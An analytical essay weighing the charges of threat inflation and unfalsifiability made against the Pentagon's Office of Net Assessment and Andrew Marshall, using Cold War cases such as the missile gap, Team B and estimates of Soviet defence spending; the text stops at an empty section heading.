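# Threat inflation and unfalsifiability: the case against competitive net assessment, and whether it applies to the AI race

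## What is competitive net assessment, and what do its critics allege?

Net assessment is a way of comparing two rivals' military strengths, weaknesses and trends over the long run to diagnose the competition between them. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small staff that Andrew Marshall led from 1973 to 2015, developed the method for the rivalry with the Soviet Union and later applied it to China. The word "competitive" refers to the premise, usually called long-term competition, that two states are in a lasting rivalry and each can shape the other's choices and costs.

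Admirers credit the office with seeing further ahead than the rest of the American government. Critics say that Marshall and the people around him overstated the threats they studied, made claims that no event could refute, supplied arguments for larger military budgets, and helped cause the rivalries they described. The claim that the United States and China are racing to reach decisive artificial intelligence first, and that one of them must win, now draws similar complaints. The complaints about net assessment can be checked against a longer record.

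### How the method works

Marshall was slow to define net assessment, as even his admirers admit, so outsiders have to infer the procedure from the office's instructions and from examples. According to the standing instruction, reproduced in the Department of Defense Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the director was to assess the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities and potential compared with those of other countries, and so to identify threats and opportunities.

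An analyst starts by choosing a competition to study, which can be a whole rivalry or one part of it, such as the balance of conventional forces in Europe or the two sides' military investment. An analyst who pairs two states has already decided that they are rivals and that the rivalry will last. Marshall made that decision before he joined the Pentagon. In 1972, while at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, he described the arms competition with the Soviet Union as "for planning purposes, endless".

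Analysts then compare the two sides' forces and trace how each has been changing. A secretary of defense can learn little from a single day's tank count about whether his position is getting better or worse. To judge that, he needs to know the trends in procurement, research and doctrine on both sides, and have some idea of where they lead.

The next step is to look for asymmetries, which are differences between the two sides that one of them could exploit. For example, Marshall sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés, which revealed deep ethnic divisions and serious demographic problems in the Red Army that a comparison of equipment would have missed. Asymmetries can also favour the rival, and a good assessment is supposed to report both kinds.

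In the last step, the analyst gives the decision-maker a diagnosis of the competition and asks questions about it, but declines to make predictions or recommendations. This is called the diagnostic stance. Marshall once advised Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, to think of the contest with Moscow as a game of chess, but never told him which moves to make. The political scientist Michael Desch, who recounts the episode in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014), doubts that Marshall was really so restrained. In his view, Marshall had a consistent policy agenda, to prepare the United States for a long rivalry in which it should be ready to use force and win.

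Both descriptions can be true. A single assessment may contain no explicit recommendation but still imply one by framing the relationship as a competition. A defense secretary who hears that the rivalry is endless, and that his side is slipping in one part of it, can work out what the next budget should contain.

### What it is not

Marshall conceived net assessment in opposition to systems analysis, the dominant method at RAND. Systems analysts combined quantitative operations research with cost-benefit analysis to shape national policy. Given a task such as destroying a certain set of targets, they would work out which mix of bombers and missiles could do it most cheaply, and recommend that mix. They treated the enemy largely as a fixed condition. In a net assessment, the enemy also makes choices, the objective isn't settled in advance, and the analysis doesn't identify a cheapest option.

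Net assessment differs from ordinary intelligence partly in its time frame. In a 1966 paper, Marshall called an opponent's current posture "a traditional military intelligence problem", a matter of finding out what the other side has, what it has bought and what it has been researching. He wanted estimates of its future posture. An intelligence estimate also describes the foreign side, while a net assessment compares that side with the American one, which is why it is called "net". The significance of a thousand new Soviet tanks, for example, depends on whether NATO has the weapons to stop them.

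Many military professionals use "net assessment" to mean a forecast of how a particular campaign or war would turn out. Marshall used the term differently, which matters for judging his work because a war can show fairly quickly that a campaign forecast was wrong.

### The office, its closure and its uncertain return

Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of Marshall's staff, tells the office's history from the defenders' side in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, agreed to create the office in 1973. They wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering its current state, its trends, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities ahead. Marshall became its director on 16 November 1973 and held the post for 41 years.

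Krepinevich estimates that the Office of Net Assessment had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, much too small to compete with the armed services or the intelligence agencies on volume. But it had access to the secretary of defense. Marshall insisted on reporting directly to the secretary so that nobody in between could block or dilute a finding. He and his allies fought attempts to move the office down the hierarchy, though not always successfully, and in 1985 it reported to an under secretary. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall in May 2015.

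On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, which drew on a copy of his memo, he reassigned the civilian staff, sent the military staff back to their services and cancelled the research contracts. He also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to fit his priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, reported the same evening that the Pentagon's spokesman had confirmed the intention to rebuild.

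The closure was not a verdict on the critics' case. Five weeks earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Hegseth to complain of financial waste and ask what net assessments the office had produced since 2007. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2025) judged the closure at least partly political, citing a Pentagon social-media post that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Neither complaint was about exaggerating foreign threats.

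The evidence for the office's current status is thin. On 24 October 2025 the *Washington Post* published a report headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* cites that report and describes the office as restored with a reduced budget. But the August 2026 edition of the Pentagon historians' list of senior officials still gives both the office and the director's post as disestablished and mentions no revival. I infer that both accounts could be correct if the office was restored at a rank too low for the list, which covers senior posts and does not claim to be complete.

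### Whose claims are on trial

Desch is the main critic of Marshall's record, and his essay reviews the main defence of that record, *The Last Warrior* (2015), by Krepinevich and Barry Watts. The book presents Marshall as a strategist who saw the long term more clearly than the bureaucracy around him. Desch sees a public official who "served too long" and pushed his insights to their most hawkish extremes. Krepinevich and Watts know the office from the inside, but they worked under Marshall and their think tank took money from him. Desch is independent of the office, but he has to judge it largely from outside because, by his count, it had declassified only one of about 25 net assessments.

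That secrecy encourages a confusion which runs through the whole dispute. People speak of "net assessment" when they may mean any of these:

- the classified assessments that ONA itself wrote for the secretary of defense;
- the public books, articles and studies of its alumni and contractors;
- the estimates of other bodies, such as the CIA or Team B, the outside panel that in 1976 reviewed the CIA's evidence on Soviet strategic aims and reached darker conclusions.

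Desch's criticism shifts among all of them. He faults Marshall for consulting for the Gaither Committee, an alarmist panel on American defences that sat in the 1950s, years before ONA existed. He also cites Marshall's contribution to Team B, which was not an ONA product either. And he suggests judging the office by what its alumni published, because Krepinevich and Watts themselves call that work the best available guide to the method. They may be right, but an alumnus writing for a journal chooses his own topic and answers to different readers, so his mistakes are weak evidence of what the secretary of defense read.

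ONA's work was not fully separate from the CIA's. In a 1991 letter to a senior CIA official, Marshall called the agency's estimates of Soviet defence programmes "the major foundation" for his office's report on military investment. When ONA relied on a CIA figure, any error in it carried over into the assessment. When Marshall disputed the CIA's figure, as he did for years over the cost of the Soviet military effort, a mistake by one of them may count in favour of the other. Defenders who claim the office showed foresight need dated documents as much as critics who accuse it of alarmism. Krepinevich, for example, credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge in the 1990s.

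### What counts as threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. An estimate that later proves too high is an error, but it is inflation only if it went beyond what the evidence supported when it was made.

Suppose that in some year the available intelligence fits anything between 100 and 200 enemy missiles. An analyst reports that range, with 180 as her best guess, and the archives later show that there were 90. She was wrong, but she did not inflate the threat. An official who announces 300 on the same evidence has inflated it, even if the archives later show 300. A second official who says "200" and leaves out the range has also inflated the threat, because the evidence allows that number but doesn't justify his certainty.

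High estimates are often defended as prudent, because when the facts are uncertain it is safer to prepare for the worst. A planner may sensibly buy protection against 200 missiles while admitting that there may be only 100, but it becomes threat inflation when 200 is presented to Congress or the public as the estimate.

A standard scholarly definition comes from Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), which describes threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), about the case for the Iraq war, lists signs of it. One is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. Another is a run of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions, since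 an honest analyst facing uncertain evidence should reach some reassuring answers as well. Kaufmann also lists a double standard that accepts alarming intelligence more easily than comforting intelligence, and circular reasoning, in which a rival's hostile aims are taken as proof that it has weapons and the weapons as proof of its hostile aims.

Thrall and Cramer's definition requires an attempt, and therefore a motive, which is hard to establish from documents. Kaufmann's signs are easier to use because a reader can look for them in the text of an estimate. Both definitions rely on a disinterested expert, who can be hard to find in a field where most experts are paid by one side of the argument or the other. Comparing a claim with the evidence available at the time avoids only some of that difficulty, because people who see the same evidence still disagree about what it supports, and historians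 have to reconstruct who had seen what.

### Four separate charges

Any of the critics' four complaints can be right even if another is wrong, but critics tend to treat them as one. Defenders do the same when they answer the weakest complaint and treat the rest as answered too.

The charge of overstatement concerns particular estimates, such as how many missiles a rival has, how heavy its defence burden is (military spending divided by national output), or how aggressive its aims are. Testing the charge requires comparing each estimate with the evidence available at the time. Much of the public record for the Soviet period comes from the CIA and Team B, so evidence that their estimates were inflated counts against ONA only where the office adopted those estimates or pushed for them.

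Critics also allege that ONA's method is unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. If the competition has no end and the assessor declines to predict, it is hard to say what Moscow or Beijing could do that would count against his assessment. This charge is hard to combine with the charge of overstatement, because nobody can show that a claim was too high if nothing could count against it. A critic who makes both charges has to direct overstatement at the specific numbers and unfalsifiability at the framework used to interpret them.

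The budget charge concerns the interests of ONA, its contractors and its alumni. It could hold even if their work was accurate, since an accurate account of Soviet submarines helps a shipbuilder as much as an inflated one. The relevant evidence is who paid for the work, who quoted it, and whether ONA ever told its patrons something they did not want to hear.

Finally, critics allege that net assessment helps create the rivalry it describes, a charge that applies to anyone whose assessments influenced American policy. The strongest version is that this was a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false when first held and causes the behaviour that makes it true. If Moscow was bent on competing from the start, the belief was never false and this version fails. Even then, American preparations could have made Moscow less secure and prompted it to respond, a weaker charge that describes what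 scholars call a security dilemma. Marshall's own statements support both sides. Desch notes that in the 1950s and 1960s Marshall criticised the idea that arms races run on action and reaction, and argued that internal dynamics would drive Soviet behaviour. By 1999 Marshall was writing that "every action creates a reaction". If the younger Marshall was right, American assessments can have done little to provoke the Soviet build-up, but American planners also had less power to steer Soviet choices than the premise of long-term competition assumes.

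## Were Soviet forces and aims overstated?

American intelligence agencies recorded their agreed forecasts of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates. Most of the important estimates are now at least partly public, so historians can compare the forecasts with the forces Moscow later built. Raymond Garthoff did this for the whole Cold War in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and found that the estimates generally overstated the threat, with one large exception in the 1960s. From the early 1960s, the agencies mostly counted existing Soviet weapons correctly but misjudged future ones. Garthoff once worked on such estimates at the CIA and judges that agency more kindly than he does the armed services, but he gives enough figures for readers to check his findings.

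None of these papers came from ONA, which did not exist until 1973, but Marshall or people close to him took part in three of the period's main disputes over Soviet strength.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the spring of 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a panel of outside experts how best to protect American civilians from nuclear attack. More than ninety people took part, at first under the direction of H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board. While they worked, the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October.

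The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), better known as the Gaither report, warned Eisenhower that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The panel thought Moscow had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs, and feared that by late 1959 these missiles could destroy America's nuclear bombers on the ground. It wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. On Soviet aims, it found "no evidence" since 1945 "to refute the conclusion" that Moscow was expansionist. This is weak support for such a large claim, because the panel started from the conclusion and asked only whether anything refuted it.

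The panel took its Soviet figures from the intelligence agencies. According to the CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* (1957), CIA officials told a Senate subcommittee that November almost everything important in the panel's account of Soviet capabilities. The panel added a set of "net estimates" comparing American and Soviet strength, and a timetable of how the balance would shift. These additions were close, at least in form, to what Marshall's office would later produce.

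The agencies' own forecasts soon became more alarming. In December 1957 they predicted 100 deployed Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Garthoff reports that the actual number in 1961 was four.

The evidence in 1957 was thin. American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for some years, and between 1954 and March 1957 the intelligence agencies had expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After the August ICBM test and Sputnik, they moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction. They did not know how many missiles Soviet factories could make or how hard the leadership meant to push the missile program, and they filled these gaps with pessimistic assumptions because they thought this was prudent.

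In 1958 and 1959, the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had technical problems, while Air Force analysts concluded that it worked and that deployment had begun. As late as June 1961, the Air Force was forecasting up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Satellite photographs showed during 1961 that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its bulky first ICBM. Its leaders were waiting for a better missile.

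Marshall served on the Gaither panel's staff, in a small group that made quantitative assessments. Through Joseph Loftus, a former Air Force targeting analyst who had moved to RAND, he had seen intelligence on the Soviet nuclear arsenal that was closed to most of his colleagues. Desch argues in The National Interest that Marshall should have known from it that the missile gap was a myth. Yet Marshall apparently failed to persuade the panel, and he later did outside work for the presidential campaign of John F. Kennedy, who accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind.

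This is unconvincing as a criticism of Marshall's conduct in 1957. The panel reported three months after the first Soviet test, when the dispute was about what Soviet factories would produce over the next four years. A small stockpile in 1957 could not show that there would be few missiles in 1961. The CIA had access to the same kinds of secret intelligence as Marshall, and a month later it joined in forecasting up to 500 missiles. The strongest evidence against a crash programme, the pause in testing and the satellite photographs, came later.

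Marshall's defenders also point to secrecy. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a sympathetic biography, describes how Marshall obtained clearances for intercepted Soviet communications and photographs from reconnaissance flights, and could not disclose what he learned from them. After the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Alain Enthoven, a former RAND colleague, told Marshall that he now understood what Marshall and Loftus had been talking about. Secrecy explains Marshall's silence at RAND better than it explains any silence on the panel, because some panel members held clearances of their own and the CIA had briefed them extensively.

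Marshall did disagree with the panel, but about strategy. According to Schutte, he was disappointed that it assumed the United States would retaliate against Soviet cities and ignored "counterforce", meaning attacks on Soviet nuclear forces. He believed counterforce was feasible, so he presumably didn't think that the Soviet Union had very many bombers and missiles or that they were well protected.

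That gives Desch's criticism more force for 1960, when Marshall had several more years of secret intelligence to draw on and Kennedy was campaigning on American weakness. But Desch does not say what Marshall did for the campaign, and that August the intelligence agencies still forecast up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Marshall helped a candidate who was wrong about the missile gap, though nobody has produced a document in which Marshall himself claimed there was one.

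### The forecasts that were too low

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked with Marshall at RAND, published two articles in *Foreign Policy* attacking the belief that American officials always exaggerated Soviet strength. He argued that for years they had forecast too few Soviet missiles. The estimates that Garthoff later reviewed support his claim for the middle and late 1960s.

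| Estimate issued | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | no more than 209 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | no more than 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

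The forecasts were low because analysts wrongly assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, perhaps fewer than the Americans had. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had already decided on more than 1,000 ICBMs. Even the Air Force, which had an obvious interest in portraying the Soviet threat as large, predicted only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs in its dissent from the 1964 estimate.

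The agencies had made serious underestimates during the missile-gap years too. In 1960 they expected Moscow to stop at 250 launchers for the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not America, and it built 709. They also expected far fewer medium bombers than the Soviet air force acquired. Earlier they had predicted 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never had more than 150, not counting about 50 fitted out as tankers. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners cared most about reaching the United States, but those planners were at least as worried about the American and allied forces close to their borders.

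Kaufmann's test for threat inflation is a run of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions. This period therefore fits the test badly, since the agencies erred in both directions, often because they assumed the Soviet general staff thought like their own. Critics who describe the period as one long exaggeration leave out the years when the official forecast was too low and would have left a planner who trusted it unprepared. Wohlstetter's finding doesn't excuse the missile gap, because an underestimate in 1965 doesn't make the 1957 forecast any better supported.

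### Team B, 1976

The low forecasts made Washington more nervous about the Soviet build-up when it came. Hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, complained that the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent. They proposed that a group more sceptical of Soviet objectives use the same secret data to write a rival estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

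Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on Soviet objectives. Its other members were the defence scholar William Van Cleave, the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were among its advisers. The team had the summer and autumn of 1976 to do the work. Two smaller teams examined missile accuracy and air defences.

The team argued that Soviet leaders rejected the idea of mutual deterrence and were "preparing for a Third World War as if it were unavoidable". It thought they might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also denied that economic difficulties were holding back Soviet strategic forces, or were likely to in the foreseeable future.

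Garthoff concludes that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The team forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The team also overestimated the Backfire's range, which mattered because the Air Force was arguing that this medium bomber could threaten the United States. It expected a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Soviets never fielded. It worried that they would deploy the SS-16 mobile ICBM in numbers and turn their shorter-range SS-20s into ICBMs, but they did neither. In one case the team treated a lack of evidence for a Soviet weapon as a reason for concern.

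Some of these mistakes were easy to make. Team B overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles, but so did the intelligence agencies in their official estimates from 1977 to 1980, after Soviet tests had gone better than expected. The agencies did not discover the error until 1983. Team B was also partly right that Soviet civil defence deserved attention. The CIA, which had begun its own review earlier, found the programme larger than it had thought. It then estimated that an American attack would kill about 15 million people at once even if the Soviets had fully evacuated their cities and filled their shelters, and 85 million if they had made little or no preparation.

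Other claims contradicted evidence that the team could have checked in 1976. Its members and their allies called the growth in Soviet missiles and bombers "unprecedented". The Soviet Union had added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers in the five years from 1968, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. The Americans had then stopped adding missiles and begun putting several warheads on each one. By 1980, after a rapid Soviet expansion, the United States still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000.

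Team B could miss this because its report examined Soviet aims and programmes without measuring them against American forces. By Pipes's own account, it was not a net assessment. This is a problem for critics who cite the report as evidence against Marshall's method, which relies on that comparison.

The claims about Soviet aims are harder to judge, because photographs could not show what Soviet leaders hoped for. The official estimate of 1976 was divided. Its main text described a Soviet effort to be better placed than the United States if nuclear war came. State Department analysts doubted that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning position as a practical objective, while the armed services' analysts thought that they did. So some officials already held Team B's view. But Team B also said there was "no evidence" that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, four years after those leaders had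 signed a treaty that tightly restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Team B could reasonably have argued that the treaty meant less than it seemed to, but not that there was no evidence to explain.

Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist and one of Marshall's protégés, defended Team B in a discussion of Garthoff's paper. He conceded that some of its projections were wrong but thought it had made analysts consider that Soviet leaders might think differently about nuclear war and believe superiority was worth a great deal of money. Richard Betts of Columbia University saw value in making rival biases compete openly, and regretted that Team B had ended without a full confrontation between the two sides. The failures of the 1960s give Rosen's argument some support. However, a team chosen for its suspicion of Moscow was poorly placed to correct assumptions that overstated the Soviet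 threat.

Marshall's role in the exercise is unclear. Desch says he contributed but not how, and Garthoff's account doesn't mention him. Marshall had a personal link to it through Wolfe, who had worked with him on a review of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He also had an intellectual link, having long believed that Soviet strategy was about fighting a nuclear war as well as deterring one, but neither link makes him responsible for the Backfire forecast.

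The official estimates also overstated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 new or modernised systems, the agencies overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated one. By 1982 CIA analysts had noticed the pattern. Each programme looked plausible by itself, but together they would have required an enormous and unlikely rise in Soviet military spending. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote to explain the problem, but those in charge of the estimate did not accept it, and the overestimates continued. Their persistence is stronger evidence of inflation than any single bad forecast, because by then the government's own analysts knew the estimates tended to be too high.

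### Could NATO have held in Europe?

In the late 1980s, officials and scholars disagreed about whether NATO could stop a Soviet and Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany without using nuclear weapons. Many officials feared it could not. A group of scholars known as the optimists, among them John Mearsheimer and Barry Posen, thought it probably could, and no war ever tested either view. In the journal *International Security*, Eliot Cohen, who had worked under Marshall, challenged the optimists' methods and their confidence. Krepinevich and Watts present the exchange as a good example of net assessment in practice. Desch finds Cohen's approach oracular and doubts that it answered the optimists.

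The difficulty was partly that the number of divisions was a poor guide to fighting strength. A review of Soviet manpower in 1960 led American analysts to study the Soviet army's 175 divisions more closely. They had believed the divisions were manned at 70 per cent on average, but they later estimated about half that. The divisions in East Germany were much more fully manned, so a surprise attack by the forces already in place was a quite different problem from a slower attack after mobilisation.

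Public comparisons could also mislead by leaving out allies. Garthoff describes how CIA analysts and some members of Congress asked for comparisons of NATO with the Warsaw Pact, since neither superpower would have fought alone in Europe. The CIA's leaders resisted for most of the 1980s and kept comparing the United States with the Soviet Union. Leaving out Britain, France, West Germany and the rest of NATO made the Soviet advantage look larger than the one NATO would have faced.

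Krepinevich and Watts claim that Marshall was on the less alarmist side. According to Desch, they say he recognised the weaknesses of the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces early and challenged the "exaggerated threat" in the intelligence agencies' worst-case assessments. The interviews he sponsored with Soviet émigrés fit this account, but the assessments that would prove it are mostly still classified.

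An older piece of Marshall's work gives a little independent support. Schutte recounts that Marshall spent 19 months in Paris from August 1963, working on NATO planning, and came away unimpressed by the Europeans. He calculated that NATO's western European members together spent about four-fifths as much as the Soviet Union on defence, but they wasted much of the money by duplicating effort, keeping too many men and buying too little new equipment. He thought NATO was weak, but he blamed its own members rather than overwhelming Soviet resources.

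Desch asks why Marshall felt such urgency about competing with Moscow if he did see the Pact's weaknesses. This is a good question about Marshall's policy, but in asking it Desch drops the accusation that Marshall overstated Soviet forces in Europe. A strategist can think a rival is weaker than it looks and still want to press the advantage.

Desch believes the 1991 Gulf War, in which American ground forces routed the Iraqi army, supports the optimists. The war does show that American weapons, training and tactics could defeat a large army with mostly Soviet equipment far more easily than many people had expected, and that tank numbers alone were a poor basis for predicting how the Americans would do.

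But the war was a poor test of the European question. The United States and its partners had more than five months to assemble their forces, bombed the Iraqis for over five weeks, and then attacked across open desert at a time of their choosing. In Europe the Soviets would have chosen the time, and NATO would have had to defend crowded territory, perhaps before its reinforcements arrived. The coalition was also fighting Iraqi soldiers rather than Soviet ones, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its homeland. Both Marshall's admirers and his critics cite the easy victory, since Krepinevich and Watts credit Marshall with expecting it and Desch counts it against Cohen.

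Soviet policy changed before anyone could settle the matter. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions and 5,000 tanks from eastern Europe. Less than a week earlier, American agencies had reported in an estimate that they saw no clear sign of new Soviet thinking on security. Whatever the balance of tanks had been, the agencies were late to see that Gorbachev wanted to reduce Soviet forces.

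### Error, inflation or neither

The missile gap began as an error. In late 1957 the agencies had little evidence, and their forecast of up to 500 missiles was a bad guess about decisions that Moscow had not yet carried out. The Air Force turned the error into inflation by still forecasting more than a thousand missiles after the pause in testing had given the other services reason for doubt. The Gaither panel made an honest mistake about Soviet missiles because it relied on the agencies, but it was surer of Soviet aims than its evidence justified. Marshall's part in the episode does not support a charge of either error or inflation against him.

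Team B's report inflated the Soviet threat. Several of its technical forecasts were ordinary errors, but the report also called the Soviet build-up unprecedented when American figures showed otherwise, and it presented a contested reading of Soviet aims as though no contrary evidence existed. Without a record of what Marshall gave Team B, critics can fairly say only that he took part.

On the European balance, Cohen overstated neither Soviet forces nor Soviet aims. He questioned whether the optimists were justified in their confidence that NATO would hold, but he did not claim that it would lose. The official comparisons that left out America's allies did inflate the threat, but the CIA's leadership produced them, and nothing connects them to Marshall's office.

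## Who was right about Soviet military spending?

In his longest dispute with the CIA, Marshall argued that the agency underestimated the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military. He also thought the CIA made that economy look healthier than it was. Together, these beliefs describe a poor country straining to keep up with the United States, which fits badly with the charge of threat inflation. But Marshall also claimed that the Soviet military effort was larger than the CIA's comparisons showed, which is much closer to what his critics accuse him of.

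### What a higher burden means

A country's defence burden is its military spending, M, divided by its output, Y:

burden = M / Y

If M is 12 and Y is 100, the burden is 12 per cent. Suppose an analyst then discovers that the economy is only half as large as she had thought, so that Y is 50. Her estimate of the burden rises to 24 per cent, but the country has no more tanks than before. Its government is spending twice as large a share of output on the same army as she had thought, and will find it harder to pay for a bigger one.

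The burden also rises if the analyst has underestimated M. She may have missed some of the rival's weapons, which would make the rival stronger than she thought. Or she may have counted the weapons correctly but underestimated what the rival pays for each, which would make it as strong as she thought but less efficient.

Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, disagreed greatly with the CIA about how strained the Soviet Union was, but hardly at all about the size of its military effort. At a 2001 conference on the CIA's record, whose papers Haines and Leggett collected in *Watching the Bear*, he put the military burden at close to 25 per cent of Soviet output, while the CIA had put it at 11 to 15 per cent. He also thought Soviet output was no more than 30 per cent of American output, while the CIA's estimate was around 50 per cent. Soviet military spending therefore comes to 7.5 per cent of American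 output both on Wolf's figures (25 per cent of 30) and on the CIA's, taking the top of its range (15 per cent of 50). The match is only rough, because the burden and the comparison of output use different prices.

### Comparing the two forces in dollars

The burden alone doesn't show whether Soviet forces were larger than American ones. To compare them, CIA analysts used a method called dollar costing. They counted Soviet soldiers, ships, aircraft and other items, and added up what each would cost at American prices.

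In a series of articles beginning in 1980, the economist Franklyn Holzman objected that this method favoured the Soviet side. An invented example shows why. Country S has 4 million soldiers and 100 units of equipment, while country U has 2 million soldiers and 200 units. A soldier costs $20,000 in U and 2,000 roubles in S. A unit of equipment costs $0.5 billion in U and 0.5 billion roubles in S.

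| Prices used | Cost of S's forces | Cost of U's forces | S as a share of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $130 billion | $140 billion | 93% |
| Roubles | 58 billion roubles | 104 billion roubles | 56% |

The forces are the same in both rows. S has many soldiers because it conscripts them and pays them almost nothing, and dollar costing then values each of them at an American wage. Under this method, S can even overtake U without recruiting anyone. If U raises its soldiers' pay to $30,000, the dollar cost rises to $170 billion for S's forces and $160 billion for U's.

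Both rows are correct. Each country tends to buy more of what is cheap at home, so its military effort looks larger when measured in the other country's prices. An official who sees only the dollar row will think the two efforts are nearly equal, and will be misled if he doesn't know about the other row.

James Noren, a retired CIA economist, reviewed the agency's actual comparisons in Haines and Leggett's volume. The comparisons support Holzman on the direction of the bias, though the effect was smaller than in the example. For 1973 to 1987, Soviet defence activities cost 21 per cent more than American ones in dollars and 7 per cent more in roubles. Analysts calculated the rouble figure indirectly because they had no Soviet prices for American weapons. When the CIA included both sides' allies in a comparison for 1976 to 1986, NATO's programmes cost 15 per cent more than the Warsaw Pact's,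 even at American prices.

### Marshall's case and the revision of 1976

In September 1975 Marshall sent Congress's Joint Economic Committee a letter and a long paper, both since declassified (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). He complained that people often confused the burden of Soviet defence, meaning its share of output, with the size of the Soviet military effort relative to the American one. He thought the burden was probably 10 to 20 per cent, while past CIA studies had estimated 6 to 8 per cent.

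His main argument was about the CIA's rates for converting dollars into roubles. Its analysts could often estimate what a Soviet ship would cost in an American yard better than what Moscow paid for it, so they estimated the dollar cost and converted it at a ratio based on how efficient they believed Soviet shipyards were. At 0.4 roubles to the dollar, a ship that would cost $100 million to build in America would cost Moscow 40 million roubles. If Soviet yards were less efficient than the analysts believed, and the right ratio was 0.9, the same ship would cost 90 million.

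Marshall told the committee that the CIA had just found an error of this kind. Its analysts had concluded from unclassified Soviet publications that major Soviet warships, excluding weapons and electronics, cost more than twice as many roubles as the agency had thought. He suspected similar errors for other equipment. He also argued that official prices did not reflect many costs of Soviet defence. For instance, the military had first claim on the best scientists, and the government placed some civilian factories in remote areas partly for national security.

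The CIA published its own revision in May 1976. It put the burden at 11 to 13 per cent, depending on how broadly it defined defence, and raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion. About 90 per cent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, so only two or three billion roubles of it came from programmes the agency had missed. The CIA said the revision did not change its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces.

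Marshall was therefore right that the CIA's old figure was too low, and he had said so eight months before the agency published a new one. This was less impressive than it sounds. As he told the committee, the CIA was already losing confidence in its estimate, and he was drawing partly on the agency's own work on ships. New intelligence also suggested that total Soviet spending was about double the American estimates. And his range was so wide that he would have been right if the figure had been either 11 or 19 per cent.

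Marshall had a weaker case on the size of the Soviet effort. He argued that dollar costing understated it, the opposite of Holzman's criticism. The four main omissions he listed were support from civilian ministries, the cost of remote and cold locations, some military manpower, and the growing sophistication of Soviet weapons. Some were real. An intelligence review had recently found that past estimates missed about 600,000 military personnel. Marshall also admitted that any choice of prices was partly arbitrary. But correcting any of the four omissions would have made the Soviet effort look larger, so Kaufmann's warning about analysts who always find the alarming answer applies here. It doesn't apply to Marshall's estimate of the burden, which implied that Moscow was getting less for its money than the CIA believed.

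Others drew different conclusions from a high Soviet military burden. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, recounts that two of the CIA's fiercest critics, former employee William Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde, accused the agency of understating the Soviet effort. Both objected to American restraint, but for different reasons. Rosefielde saw Soviet strength and concluded that the United States was unprepared for war. Lee concluded that the Soviet economy had reached its limit, so arms control would spare Moscow a race that only the Americans could speed up.

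### The slowdown that the CIA missed

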